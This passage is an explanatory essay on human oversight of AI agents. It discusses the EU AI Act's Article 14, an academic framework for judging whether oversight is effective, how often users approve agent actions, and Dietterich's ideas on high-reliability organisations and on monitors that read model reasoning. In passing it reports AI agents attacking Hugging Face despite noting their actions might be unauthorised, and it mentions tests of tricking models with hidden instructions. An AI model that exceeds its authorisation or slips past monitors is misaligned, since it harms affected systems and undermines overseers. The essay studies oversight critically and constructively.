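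In another test, which Anthropic commissioned, all 720 attempts to trick each of its newest models with hidden instructions failed while the check was on. By the 3/n rule, the success rate should be below about 0.4%. But the attempts were 72 scenarios repeated ten times each, and if repeating a scenario nearly always gives the same result, the bound is closer to 4%. Anthropic still advises people to review an agent's actions themselves when the agent makes important changes to live systems.

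### What Article 14 requires

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires human oversight of AI systems that it classes as high-risk. These include systems that employers use to choose between job applicants and systems that control critical infrastructure. Under Article 14, suppliers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Those overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, notice when it behaves abnormally, override its output and stop it safely. Article 26 requires organisations that use the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary training and authority.

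Article 14 also names automation bias, and requires suppliers to enable overseers to remain aware that they may rely too much on the system's output. The requirement is sensible but a weak remedy, because people's attention still wanders and they still fall into routine when they know about these tendencies, and a warning does not give them more time to check.

For some systems that identify people from their faces or other physical features, two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. If each person independently caught 13.6% of errors, together they would catch 25%, but they would catch fewer if they both trusted the machine for the same reasons.

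The article would have done little about the incidents of 2026. Under the Act, a coding agent is not high-risk simply because it acts by itself, and most testing that companies do before releasing a system is not covered. The Act also does not set the share of errors an overseer must catch.

These duties have not started yet. They were due to apply to most high-risk uses from 2 August 2026, but an amending law took effect six days earlier. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), it moved the start to 2 December 2027 for some systems and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety rules, such as medical devices. Australia may also legislate. Information Age reports that the Medicare breach has strengthened the Australian government's case for an AI safety law in 2027.

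### A safeguard or a way to shift blame

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) sets out a framework for judging whether human oversight works. It defines oversight as a deliberate activity in which people monitor an AI system and intervene to reduce its risks, and considers it effective only if it makes harm less likely or less severe. The overseer needs enough understanding to recognise a problem and enough control to act on it.

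The framework describes several layers of oversight. In real-time oversight, somebody stops or corrects a single output, as a Claude Code user does by refusing a command. In systemic oversight, developers look for patterns across many outputs and change the system. Compliance staff can also enforce laws and contracts. OpenAI's review of past runs was systemic oversight. It came far too late to prevent the Medicare breach, but it revealed a weakness the Australian government did not know it had.

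The case for human oversight is that people can deal with risks that technical safeguards don't remove. They can judge whether an action is fair, or notice that something makes no sense, as Petrov did when the computer reported five missiles. They also seem to pay more attention when they have a real decision to make. Claude Code users reject only 3% of requests to approve single actions, but 39% of the plans that the agent presents before it starts. Many of those rejections must reflect taste rather than safety, but users are evidently reading the plans.

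Critics of oversight reply that it can leave people responsible for harm they had no real power to prevent. Gaube and her colleagues accept that badly designed oversight creates an illusion of control. If 1,000 users each received one dangerous request, then at the rate in Anthropic's experiment, 136 would refuse it and 864 would approve it. The refusals would prevent some harm, but the developer would also have 864 records of a user agreeing to the action. The developer may then feel less need for other protection, as Uber did when it relied on one safety driver.

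The critics have the better argument about approving single actions in long sessions. A check that misses about 95% of dangerous commands after 50 requests protects the developer's reputation more than it protects the user. Their argument is much weaker against reviewing plans, investigating alerts or deciding when to shut a system down, because people doing those jobs have more time and better information. A company can also measure whether a particular form of oversight works by planting harmless imitations of dangerous actions, as airports do with pictures of weapons, and counting how many its reviewers stop. Without such a test, it does not know whether its reviewers reduce harm.

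### Agents in a high-reliability organisation

The on-call staff who let the ExploitGym test continue on 27 June could have recommended stopping it. Another team had seen similar behaviour a month earlier, but the two observations were never properly connected. *Robust Artificial Intelligence and Robust Human Organizations*, by the computer scientist Thomas Dietterich, describes how high-reliability organisations try to avoid missing such connections. They circulate reports of anomalies widely instead of sending them up a fixed chain, hoping that someone with the right knowledge will see them. They also treat a period without failures as a sign that they may not be looking hard enough.

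Dietterich argued in 2018 that nobody should use AI where the surrounding organisation cannot become this reliable. His example was face recognition by the police in South Wales. At 15 public events, the software correctly identified 234 people with outstanding arrest warrants and raised 2,451 false alarms, so 91% of its alarms were wrong. That error rate is manageable for staff who have time to check each match, but not for an officer facing someone who might be armed.

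Applied to agents, his rule would limit a fleet to the number whose alarms the staff can properly investigate. In the invented example above, nine reviewers could handle 30,000 agents if each alarm took ten seconds. If each took ten minutes, the company would need 500 reviewers or a much smaller fleet. A company that kept to this limit would be at a disadvantage against competitors that did not, and Dietterich does not explain in his short paper how to enforce it.

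He also proposed that AI systems should watch the people around them for overconfidence and fading attention, with the power to halt operations. A program could easily notice when someone had approved 50 requests in a row, spending only a few seconds on each, and make that person take a break. Monitoring an agent is harder. OpenAI is investing in software that reads its models' written reasoning, and some of the agents that attacked Hugging Face had written that their actions might be unauthorised. But a monitor built from the same model as the agent could miss the same problems. Dietterich recommended combining different models so that one model's mistake is less likely to go unnoticed. Human reviewers differ from the software even more, yet in the Claude Code results they caught only six of the 116 commands it missed, which is a reason to measure how much each extra check adds.
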